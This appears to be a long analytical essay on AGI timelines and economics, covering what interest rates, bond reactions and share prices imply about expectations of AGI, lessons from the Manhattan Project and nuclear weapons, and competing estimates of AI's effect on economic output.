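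The second step of the argument is weaker than the first. Anthropic's revenue is already close to $100 billion a year without it having built AGI by most definitions, and Walmart's is about $700 billion from ordinary retailing. Revenue of $10 trillion would be about 9% of world output, and AI that customers valued that highly within three years would probably have to be AGI or something close to it. But the argument then becomes circular, because someone who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2028 has the same reason to doubt that revenue will reach $10 trillion by then. Extending the line on a chart gives them no new reason to believe either. Revenue is still a useful measure of how quickly AI is becoming valuable, and its extraordinary growth in 2026 fits short timelines better than long ones.

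### The interest-rate argument

Revenue and contracts show what people expect from particular companies, while interest rates should reflect what they expect for the whole economy. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon.

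The reasoning starts with saving. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to save for 2040 and might prefer to borrow. Someone who expects AI to have killed everyone by 2040 has even less reason to save. If many people save less and borrow more, lenders can charge more. In its simplest form, the rule is

real interest rate = time preference + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

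Time preference is how much people favour having something now over having it a year later. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. At a value of 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. With a time preference of 1% a year, the rule gives:

| Expected growth per year | Interest rate if aversion is 1 | Interest rate if aversion is 2 |
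|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

A risk of extinction also raises interest rates. If lenders think there is a 5% chance each year that nobody will be alive to repay them, they will want a rate about five percentage points higher. High rates would therefore show that investors expected an enormous change, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since stayed below the levels in the lower rows of the table. In May 2026 the US government was paying 2.7% above inflation on its 30-year inflation-protected bonds, according to Wachter and Wachter.

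This is strong evidence against some beliefs and weak evidence against others. Suppose that if AGI arrives by 2036, growth stays at 2% until then and is 10% for the next 20 years, while without AGI it stays at 2% throughout. With an aversion of 1, a promise to pay $1 in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today in the world without AGI, and only 8 cents in the world with it. Investors who don't know which world they are in will pay the average, weighted by how likely they think each is:

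| Chance of AGI by 2036 | Price today of $1 in 30 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41 cents | 3.0% |
| 20% | 34 cents | 3.6% |
| 50% | 24 cents | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8 cents | 8.3% |

Most of the bond's value comes from the world in which AGI never arrives, so even a 20% chance of AGI adds only about 0.6 percentage points to the real interest rate. Nobody knows people's time preference accurately enough to detect a difference that small. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% would make a 20% chance consistent with a real rate of 2.7%. A 50% chance would require a time preference of −1%, which means people would rather consume later than now. By this rule, investors as a group don't think AGI is likely to bring 10% growth from 2036. They may still think AGI itself is likely if they expect its effect on growth to be small or slow.

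### How bonds react to new models

Studying how interest rates change when AI news arrives avoids having to guess what rates would be without AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) compares yields on US government bonds (the interest rates they pay at their current price) before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors treated a new model as a sign of faster growth, yields should have risen.

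Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To separate good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for "general" AI earlier or later around each release. The drops were concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier.

Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often changes this large would happen by chance. Within 15 trading days of a release, and allowing for the number of bonds they examined, the probability was about 4% on one test and 8% on another. Over 30 trading days, it was 13% and 15%. The pattern is probably real, but the evidence is limited. The drops also can't all have been permanent unless something else pushed yields up, because thirty drops of 0.1 percentage points add up to three points,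 which is more than the 2.7% yield.

Under the simple rule, the results oddly imply that the average new model made investors expect annual growth in consumption to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to be about 0.1 percentage points lower. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the study, shows that bond prices can't be used to distinguish two such outcomes, "doom" and "bliss", because money is useless both to the dead and to people who already have everything they want. Each release may have reassured investors that AI was an ordinary technology, but it is hard to see why the models that made forecasters expect AGI sooner would have reassured them most.

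### Why rates could stay low even if AGI is near

One possible answer is that AI makes the future more uncertain, and people save more when they are uncertain. Wachter and Wachter calculate interest rates for an economy in which AI eventually dominates production. Each year there is a 4% chance of a boom that nearly doubles consumption. This adds about 3.7 points to average growth, so the simple rule with an aversion of 1 predicts that interest rates will rise by the same amount. In their model, which takes account of how much people dislike risk, rates rise much less:

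| Risk aversion | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.95 points |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.53 points |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.08 points |

Investors in this economy know that the boom may not come for decades, and they value a safe bond because it pays the same either way. At a risk aversion of 3, the extra return they demand for holding shares instead of bonds rises by about three percentage points. If Wachter and Wachter are right, uncertainty about AI shows up mainly in the return on shares, and safe interest rates are a poor guide to it. However, the booms in their model arrive at random over a very long period. A widespread belief that AGI would transform growth by a particular date should raise interest rates more than such booms do.

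The gains from AGI may also go to few people. The simple rule assumes that everyone gains equally, but most workers might reasonably fear losing their jobs to AGI and save more as a result. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Expectations of unequal gains could also explain why yields fell around new releases. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compared those releases with releases of "open" models, which anyone can download and run. According to Andrews and Farboodi, yields rose around the open releases. Investors may have expected open models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

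A third explanation for the drop in yields is that faster growth would make the American government's debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending does, so the government is better able to repay what it owes. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more and could lower yields by about 0.7 points. Wachter and Wachter also think faster growth would make the debt safer, but they estimate that two points of extra growth would lower yields by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. These estimates are so far apart that it is hard to say how much of the drop this explains.

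Growth may also change what money can buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AGI leads to treatments that add decades to people's lives, for example, a dollar might be worth more in 2045 than it is now, and people might save to pay for them.

Finally, traders may be wrong. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and there is no obvious reason to think bond traders have done better. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). A trader who noticed the mistake could profit by betting against long-term bonds. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.7% to 4.7%, a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end would lose about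 45% of its value.

But the bet pays only when other investors change their minds. A fund that correctly expects AGI in 2034 could lose money and clients for years before anyone agrees with it. If AGI is catastrophic, or makes everyone rich, the winnings are worth little. These problems make it more plausible that rates are wrong by a percentage point or two. They are a less convincing explanation for rates that are five points too low, because if most people expected explosive growth soon, they would also save and borrow different amounts, which would affect rates even if no trader placed a bet.

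### What share prices add

Share investors are more obviously enthusiastic. Ortutay reports that Anthropic first planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each, but demand was strong enough for it to charge $83, a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That is about 18 times its annualised revenue.

Investors could justify the price without expecting AGI, though. If they want a return of 15% a year for five years, Anthropic has to be worth about $3 trillion in late 2031. If its shares then sell for 25 times yearly profit, and profit is a quarter of revenue, it needs revenue of about $480 billion. That is six times the present figure and requires growth of 43% a year, whereas revenue has recently been growing about fivefold a year. But, as with data-centre spending, the same price also fits a very different belief, that Anthropic has a 10% chance of being worth $30 trillion in 2031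 and a 90% chance of being worthless.

Prices across the whole stock market depend less on which company wins. Wachter and Wachter use them to estimate how often AI booms will happen after 2030. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 index were paying dividends of about 1.06% of their share prices. If investors require a real return of about 8%, the other 7% has to come from growth in dividends. Wachter and Wachter attribute all of this growth to AI booms, each of which multiplies the AI sector's productivity by 2.69, so the yearly chance of a boom is

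7% / (2.69 − 1) = about 4%

This result depends heavily on the required return, which nobody can observe. If investors require 6% instead of 8%, dividends need to grow by only about 5% a year, and the implied chance of a boom falls to about 3%. Companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, and counting that money would lower the chance further. Attributing all long-run dividend growth to AI also seems to give it too much credit, since dividends grew long before anyone was selling AI.

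Share prices are also a worse guide than bonds to expected growth, because AGI would have opposing effects on share prices. It would raise some companies' profits, but if it also raised interest rates, investors would pay less for profits that are years away. At an interest rate of 3%, $100 of profit in ten years is worth $74 today. At 11% it is worth $35, so expected profits would have to more than double to keep the share price the same. An AI company can also become very profitable by replacing workers or taking business from rivals, without making the economy grow much faster. High share prices can therefore coexist with a real interest rate of 2.7%. The simplest explanation is that investors expect AI companies to make a lot of money but do not expect most people to be much richer soon.

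## What the nuclear breakthroughs of the 1940s changed

Whether AGI would matter as much as the nuclear breakthroughs depends on how much they mattered, which varies enormously with the measure. Four measures cover most of what people mean by their impact: explosive power per kilogram, explosive power per dollar, power between states, and economic output. Nuclear technology vastly increased explosive power per kilogram, though at first not per dollar. It transformed relations between states but has added little to economic output.

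### From fission to the bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium nuclei break apart when neutrons hit them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks, according to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Each split, or fission, releases far too little energy to be useful by itself. A bomb needs a chain reaction:

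1. A neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and splits it.
2. The split releases energy and two or three new neutrons.
3. Some of these neutrons escape from the uranium, and others split more nuclei.
4. If each fission causes more than one further fission on average, the number of fissions grows with every round.

If the number of fissions doubles each round, splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 takes about 81 rounds, or about a millionth of a second. A small lump can't sustain the reaction because too many neutrons escape through its surface. The smallest amount that can is called the critical mass.

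In a reactor, each fission triggers one more on average, which produces steady heat instead of an explosion. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. Reactors also turn the common form of uranium into plutonium, which works in bombs, as uranium-235 does. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it took huge factories. Plutonium is much easier to separate, but a plutonium bomb is harder to design because explosives have to crush its core extremely fast and evenly.

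The United States built both kinds. It exploded a plutonium device in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people immediately and about 140,000 within five months, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 60% as many. Hargittai recounts in *Leo Szilard* that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

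### What the Manhattan Project took

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. About 63% went to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, gives a total of $2.2 billion because she includes 1946. An early official estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million.

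Spending on the bomb peaked in 1944 at about $940 million, or 0.4% of US GDP. The Apollo moon programme later reached the same share, and the companies building AI data centres are on course to spend about six times that share in 2026. The bomb was cheap by the standards of the war. Ord calculates that it cost as much as nine days of American war spending. The B-29 bomber programme cost about $3 billion, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

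The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, so many more worked on it at some point. At Hanford, the plutonium site, about a fifth of construction workers had to be replaced every month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people helped to make the wartime bombs, or one in 250 Americans.

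### Explosive power per kilogram

In 1940 no explosive was even twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb, known as Fat Man, was about 4,500 times as powerful, counting the weight of the whole bomb. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures this jump by asking how long earlier progress would have taken to produce it:

years of progress = number of doublings × years per doubling

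Going from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT takes about 11 doublings. Since gunpowder, the best explosives had taken roughly 600 years to double in power, so the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at that rate. If AI Impacts leaves out gunpowder or assumes that progress was linear, the jump still equals more than 3,000 years of progress. Hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing light nuclei, then raised the figure to about 5 million times TNT by 1960.

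The jump was so large because no energy source falls between chemical and nuclear ones. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists TNT at 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on the list, at 142. The weakest nuclear source on the list holds more than 580,000, and uranium holds about 80 million. A nuclear bomb can waste most of that energy and still be far more powerful than any chemical one.

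Power per kilogram is a poor measure of destruction, though. In a single raid in March 1945, American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo with ordinary incendiary bombs, more than the Hiroshima bomb killed on the day it was dropped.

### Explosive power per dollar

To compare costs, AI Impacts puts everything into 2014 dollars. An officer's remark just before the Nagasaki mission suggests that a Fat Man cost about $25 million to make, or $335 million in 2014 money. It had the power of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT, so

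cost of nuclear explosive power = $335 million / 20,000 = $16,750 per ton of TNT

TNT itself cost 44 cents a pound in 1920, equivalent to $5.20 in 2014, so a 2,000-pound ton cost $10,400. Nuclear explosive power was therefore more expensive even after the factories existed. If we include the cost of the factories, the gap is much wider:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, 2014 dollars |
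|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| One more Fat Man | $16,750 |
| First nine American bombs, sharing the project's whole cost | $111,000 |
| 3,000 weapons in a 2013 American plan | $400 |

The comparison understates the cost of conventional bombing because the prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out bomb casings, bombers and crews. A conventional raid on the scale of Hiroshima needed hundreds of aircraft, but only one bomber had to get through to drop a nuclear weapon.

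In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano compares the cost per death of nuclear bombing and firebombing. He assumes that firebombing cost about $10,000 per death and that a nuclear bomb killed about 100,000 people, so killing as many people by firebombing would have cost about $1 billion. The United States had spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and dropped two bombs, so the two methods cost about the same per death in 1945. By 1950 the United States had more than 100 bombs. Each bomb's share of the original $2 billion was then below $20 million, and building each one cost perhaps another $25 million. On these numbers, a nuclear attack was more than 20 times cheaper than firebombing. Christiano's own estimate is about ten times, and he is unsure of the figure for firebombing.

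Explosive power itself may not have become cheaper by then. If a bomb still cost as much to make as in 1945, spreading the project's cost over 100 bombs gives about $27,000 per ton of explosive power, still above the price of TNT. AI Impacts cites a Brookings book on the history of the American arsenal, which says that by 1950 people thought nuclear weapons offered "a bigger bang for a buck" but that nobody had ever checked.

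A breakthrough can therefore represent thousands of years of progress on one measure and none on another. The same could happen with AI. The first model that can do a task might initially cost more than hiring a person to do it.

### Power between states

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Christiano guesses that a four-year lead was a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the United States could have prevented the Soviet Union from building a bomb if it had been willing to use its own. The mathematician John von Neumann urged the United States to attack first while it still could.

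Several readers of Christiano's post disagree. They point out that the United States had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, that slow bombers would have had to carry them past jet fighters, and that so few bombs wouldn't have stopped the Soviet army from invading Western Europe. Christiano's claim is about what the United States could have done, so the fact that it didn't attack doesn't show whether he is right. But the monopoly was weakest in its first years, when the arsenal was tiny, and it ended before the arsenal became large.

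The monopoly was also hard to protect. Soviet spies at Los Alamos and elsewhere obtained thousands of pages of documents, which may have saved their country one to two years. The bombing of Hiroshima then revealed the most valuable secret, that such a weapon worked. Until then, a government had to risk an enormous sum on a project that might fail. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

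Once two hostile countries had enough weapons for some to survive an attack, each could destroy the other's cities in retaliation. This is the basis of deterrence, because a government that expects devastating retaliation gains nothing by striking first. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had reasoned similarly in 1940. They thought no shelter would protect people from an atomic bomb, so the best reply to a German one would be to threaten to use a similar one. By the late 1950s the physicist Leo Szilard thought the world had become more stable because both sides were so heavily armed.

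The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly in a major war, but nobody knows how much deterrence contributed to this. Any benefit must also be weighed against the danger of nuclear war, in which smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Ord thinks this might conceivably lead to human extinction. Nuclear weapons passed this test more convincingly than any other, since they changed what the strongest countries could safely do to each other, but nobody can measure the change.

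### Economic output

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also predicted the end of regional famines and much longer lives. The nuclear industry later suggested that he meant fusion, but *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concludes that he meant fission and was speaking only for himself. Electricity companies were skeptical at the time. One company president called the idea "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, so even with free uranium customers would still have to pay for power stations and cables.

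Nuclear power first supplied electricity in the mid-1950s and grew quickly in the 1970s and 1980s. Its share of the world's electricity reached about 17% in the mid-1990s and had fallen to 9% by 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The share fell because other sources grew while nuclear output hardly did. Reactors generated 2,677 terawatt-hours in 2024, only 0.5% more than in 2006, the previous record year, as pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) reports.

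Nuclear power adds little to the world economy, by a rough calculation. Reactors produced 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025. If each kilowatt-hour is worth ten cents, that is $270 billion, or about 0.25% of world output. The net gain is smaller still, because without reactors countries would have burned more coal and gas to generate electricity. Market prices leave out the large benefit of lower carbon emissions. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, estimates that using reactors instead of gas has avoided 43.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1970.

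AI could overtake nuclear energy on this test without becoming AGI. Even the moderate scenario in Wachter and Wachter's study of data-centre spending adds about 5% to American output. So anyone who says AGI will matter as much as the bomb must either mean its effect on power between states or be claiming very little.

### What experts expected

In a speech on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "the merest moonshine", according to *Nature*. Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and, while waiting at a London traffic light, thought of a way to prove Rutherford wrong. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two more neutrons, the reaction would keep growing on its own.

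People often cite Rutherford as an expert who failed to foresee the nuclear breakthroughs of the 1940s. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends him because he was discussing nuclear reactions caused by proton beams from an accelerator, and these reactions use far more energy than they release. He was right about that method. His mistake, if he made one, was to assume that every other method would fail too.

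Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction, but he considered the wrong materials, beryllium and iodine, and had no money for a systematic search. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, because they thought they were making heavier elements. Three other scientists thought of the chain reaction within about a week of learning of fission.

Szilard's foresight also achieved less than popular accounts suggest. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of his efforts, finds that his secret patent of 1934 neither kept the idea from others nor interested the military. He arranged for Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, which led to a committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the American programme to speed up later. He had more success in persuading colleagues not to publish sensitive results.

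After 1938 the main uncertainty was whether anyone could afford a bomb. That depended on how much uranium-235 it needed and how hard the uranium was to separate. Ord collects the early estimates, several of them from Britain's MAUD committee:

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Francis Perrin, 1939: a critical mass of 13 to 44 tons | The Hiroshima bomb held about 51 kg of uranium-235, more than twice what it needed |
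| Niels Bohr, 1939: impossible without turning the United States into "one huge factory" | 0.4% of GDP and 0.2% of workers at the peak |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940: "a pound or two" of uranium-235 | Far too low |
| MAUD, 1941: an explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
| MAUD, 1941: $20 million for a plant that makes ten bombs a year | More than 40 times as much |
| MAUD, 1941: running costs of $1.4 million per bomb | About 70 times as much |

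By 1941 physicists could predict the size of the explosion to within a factor of four, but their cost estimates were still badly wrong. People can evidently know that something is possible without knowing what it will cost. Bohr was too pessimistic about the cost, and the MAUD committee was far too optimistic. The committee's mistake may even have been useful, because a government that knew the true cost might never have started the project.

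The history offers some support to both sides of the argument about AGI. If AGI needs a discovery that nobody has made, as Yann LeCun believes, today's experts may be as unable to predict when it will come as Rutherford was. AGI could then follow soon after the discovery, since the bomb came only six and a half years after the discovery of fission. But Szilard knew roughly what was missing and still did not find it. If today's methods are enough, forecasters are in a position more like that of 1941 and should expect their cost estimates to be badly wrong.

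### How little one case proves

People remember Rutherford and Szilard because the bomb worked. To learn whether experts' doubts are usually wrong, we would also have to count the doubts that proved right, and nobody keeps a list of those. The same applies to huge projects. Stine compares the Manhattan Project with American government research on energy technology, which cost more than five times as much over 35 years, adjusted for inflation, and is generally considered less successful. Five countries worked on a bomb during the war, and only one finished in time.

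AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and found jumps equal to at least a century of progress at the earlier rate in 15 of them. Only ten events produced jumps that large and clearly broke with the trend. The researchers looked mainly at technologies where they already suspected a jump, so such jumps are probably much rarer in technology in general. A forecaster who expects one in AI therefore needs a reason specific to AI.

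### Whether AI has a critical mass

Recursive self-improvement might be such a reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, compares it to a nuclear pile, the stack of uranium and graphite in an early reactor. Adding uranium does little until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the reaction grows rapidly. In the same way, making AI more intelligent might change little until it can improve itself faster than people can improve it.

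*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) argues that people confuse the sudden reaction of a single pile at critical mass with the jump in explosive power from one generation of weapons to the next. That jump was equal to 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and Grace attributes most of it to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if there had been no critical mass and weapons had improved steadily over those seven years, they would still have made about 1,000 years of progress every year. The critical mass can therefore account for only a tiny part of the jump, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the gap between the two kinds of energy.

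A month later she gave the critical mass a somewhat larger role. New technologies often start out feeble. The first jet-powered cars to beat ordinary ones, for example, were only slightly faster. She argued that nuclear weapons couldn't start that way because there is no explosion below the critical mass. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, and that the United States later built one with the power of only about ten tons of TNT. But that weapon was small, and still far more powerful for its weight than any chemical explosive.

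Grace's argument seems right as far as it goes. The 7,000-year figure is evidence about physics and gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. Christiano gives much the same explanation. He thinks the case for a sudden jump is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology.

It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's comparison, however, because his point is that a small change can have an enormous effect if it crosses a threshold, and that doesn't depend on the jump in explosive power. If each fission causes 0.99 others on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/23,000 of its original size after 1,000 rounds, but if each causes 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. The model of AI research described earlier has a similar threshold, since progress speeds up on its own only if r is high enough.

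The comparison is weakest on speed. A bomb explodes almost instantly because each round of fission takes about a hundred-millionth of a second. In AI research, a round means having an idea, testing it and training a better model, which takes weeks or months. Even an AI that had passed the threshold might take years to become a thousand times better, which would give people time to notice.

Once developed, AI could still spread faster than nuclear weapons did. One of Christiano's readers points out that the United States needed about five years to mass-produce nuclear weapons, whereas software is easy to copy. Running the copies takes chips, but the data centres companies are building for today's models could run a better model as soon as it was ready.

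## How fast AGI could change the economy

Estimates of what AI could add to economic output within ten years range from less than 1% to more than 1,000%. The economists who made them mostly use similar theories but disagree about how much work AI will take over, how quickly companies will adopt it, and whether the remaining work will limit growth.

### Acemoglu's 0.7%

The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he predicted that AI would raise American total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7% over ten years. His calculation multiplies four numbers:

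1. AI could affect 19.9% of the tasks in the economy.
2. Companies can profitably use it for 23% of those tasks.
3. Where they use it, they save 27% of the labour cost.
4. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

The method is sensible, because halving the cost of something that makes up 1% of spending can't save more than half a percent of the total. But its numbers are out of date. The 27% comes from early studies of call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, but a model can now do a day of a physicist's calculations for under $3. The 19.9% comes from a 2023 assessment, made before AI agents could finish programming tasks that take a person a week.

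In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) replaced some of these numbers with results from a new experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Pay per task was fixed, so base earnings per minute measured speed, and people with AI earned 81% more per minute. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali projected this five years ahead and estimated that workers with AI would be 175% more productive than those without it. He then used 175% in place of Acemoglu's 27%, assumed that using AI would always be profitable, and got a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years.

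That figure is too high, because the formula needs a cost saving and nobody can save 175% of a cost. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the time, so the saving is 64%:

0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 = 7%

This is still ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Most of the increase comes from dropping the 23%, so the result depends heavily on whether companies can profitably use AI wherever it would help.

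AGI would also change the first number, the share of work AI can do. If it could do half of all work at a tenth of the labour cost, the same formula would give a saving of 26% (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.57). Acemoglu's 0.7% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the AI of about 2023, but it is of little use for predicting the effects of AGI.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a different objection, that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but dismisses its effect on research in a sentence. Faster research could raise the growth rate for as long as the speedup lasted, whereas a one-off cost saving raises output only once.

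For Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, the company's model Claude estimated how much time it had saved on each task in a sample of conversations. The paper projects that if the whole economy used AI in this way, American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year for ten years, or about 20% in total, even if the models never improved. Anthropic has an interest in a high number, and Claude was estimating the benefits of its own work.

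### A country of geniuses

Wachter and Wachter equate Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 300 million extra workers. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and 10 million copies at 30 times human speed would do the work of 300 million people. Wachter and Wachter assume each worker would produce $175,000 a year, the average for people who do cognitive work today, for a total of about $52 trillion. That is about 1.7 times the current output of the United States and nearly half of the world's.

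The calculation assumes that even the last of these workers would produce as much as the average worker does now. The United States has roughly 165 million workers, so the additions would make its workforce 2.8 times as large, with no more laboratories, factories or vehicles to use at first. In the equation that Wachter and Wachter use for output, multiplying labour by 2.8 while capital stays the same multiplies output by 2.8^(2/3), or about two. The gain would be about $31 trillion at first, and would grow as companies built more for the new workers to use. It could also exceed $52 trillion, since geniuses might invent things that an average office worker wouldn't.

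The highest growth estimates come from models in which AI can do everything people do. Today, a country can acquire machines faster than it can gain workers, so each new machine eventually adds less than the last. If AI could do people's work, the economy could reinvest its output in more labor as well as more machines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that people often use such arguments to predict world growth of more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, output would grow almost 14-fold in ten years.

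| Estimate | Added output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% over ten years | AI of about 2023, used for less than 5% of tasks |
| Merali's data, using a 64% cost saving | 7% over ten years | AI keeps improving but affects only a fifth of tasks |
| Anthropic | About 20% over ten years | Today's models spread everywhere and nothing else limits output |
| Amodei's description, as Wachter and Wachter read it | About 170% of US output | Each of 300 million new workers is as valuable as today's average |
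| Growth of 30% a year | About 1,300% over ten years | AI can do all work, including making more machines |

Wachter and Wachter's own scenarios, with gains of 5% to 58% by about 2030, fall in the middle. The first three rows describe AI as a tool that helps people with some of their work, and only the last two describe something like AGI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what AI will be able to do, and the rest is about how long the economy would take to use it.

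### Why the benefits might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even AGI would change the economy slowly, because companies would first have to build products, train staff and reorganise work, and lawmakers would have to decide what to allow. They argue that steam power alone was not enough to start the Industrial Revolution, since the Roman Empire had it and did not industrialise.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can cause serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. They also doubt that AI has spread as fast as headlines suggest.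 In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used for at most 3.5% of working hours.

AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy prediction tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their employers to organise it. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A language model can fit into many jobs without a special product, because people can consult it as they would a junior colleague. AI Futures Project also thinks that rapid adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces would be enough to transform the world. More capable AI could then help remove other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut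 red tape. The group accepts that factories would be harder to change.

These replies show that people start using AI quickly, but that doesn't mean they produce much more. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan may make better decisions while seeing the same number of patients. To treat more patients, the clinic would have to change how it works, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue is the slow step.

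The suggestion that AI could do some of the adapting is more persuasive. Electrification took decades partly because factory owners had to replace machinery and redesign buildings. An AI company can update its model for every customer overnight, and AGI could write the software that connects the model to a firm's records and teach the staff to use it. But it couldn't decide who is liable for its mistakes or force a hospital to trust it. In jobs like programming, adoption will probably be much faster than it was for electricity, but not in jobs where regulators have to agree first.

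### What companies and statistics report

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any part of the business, so later figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports higher use among large firms, with recent averages of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

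The overall share of American businesses using AI is growing by about eight percentage points a year. If that pace continues, half will be using it by the end of 2029 and 90% by late 2034. That would be quick for a technology used throughout the economy, but a business counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question.

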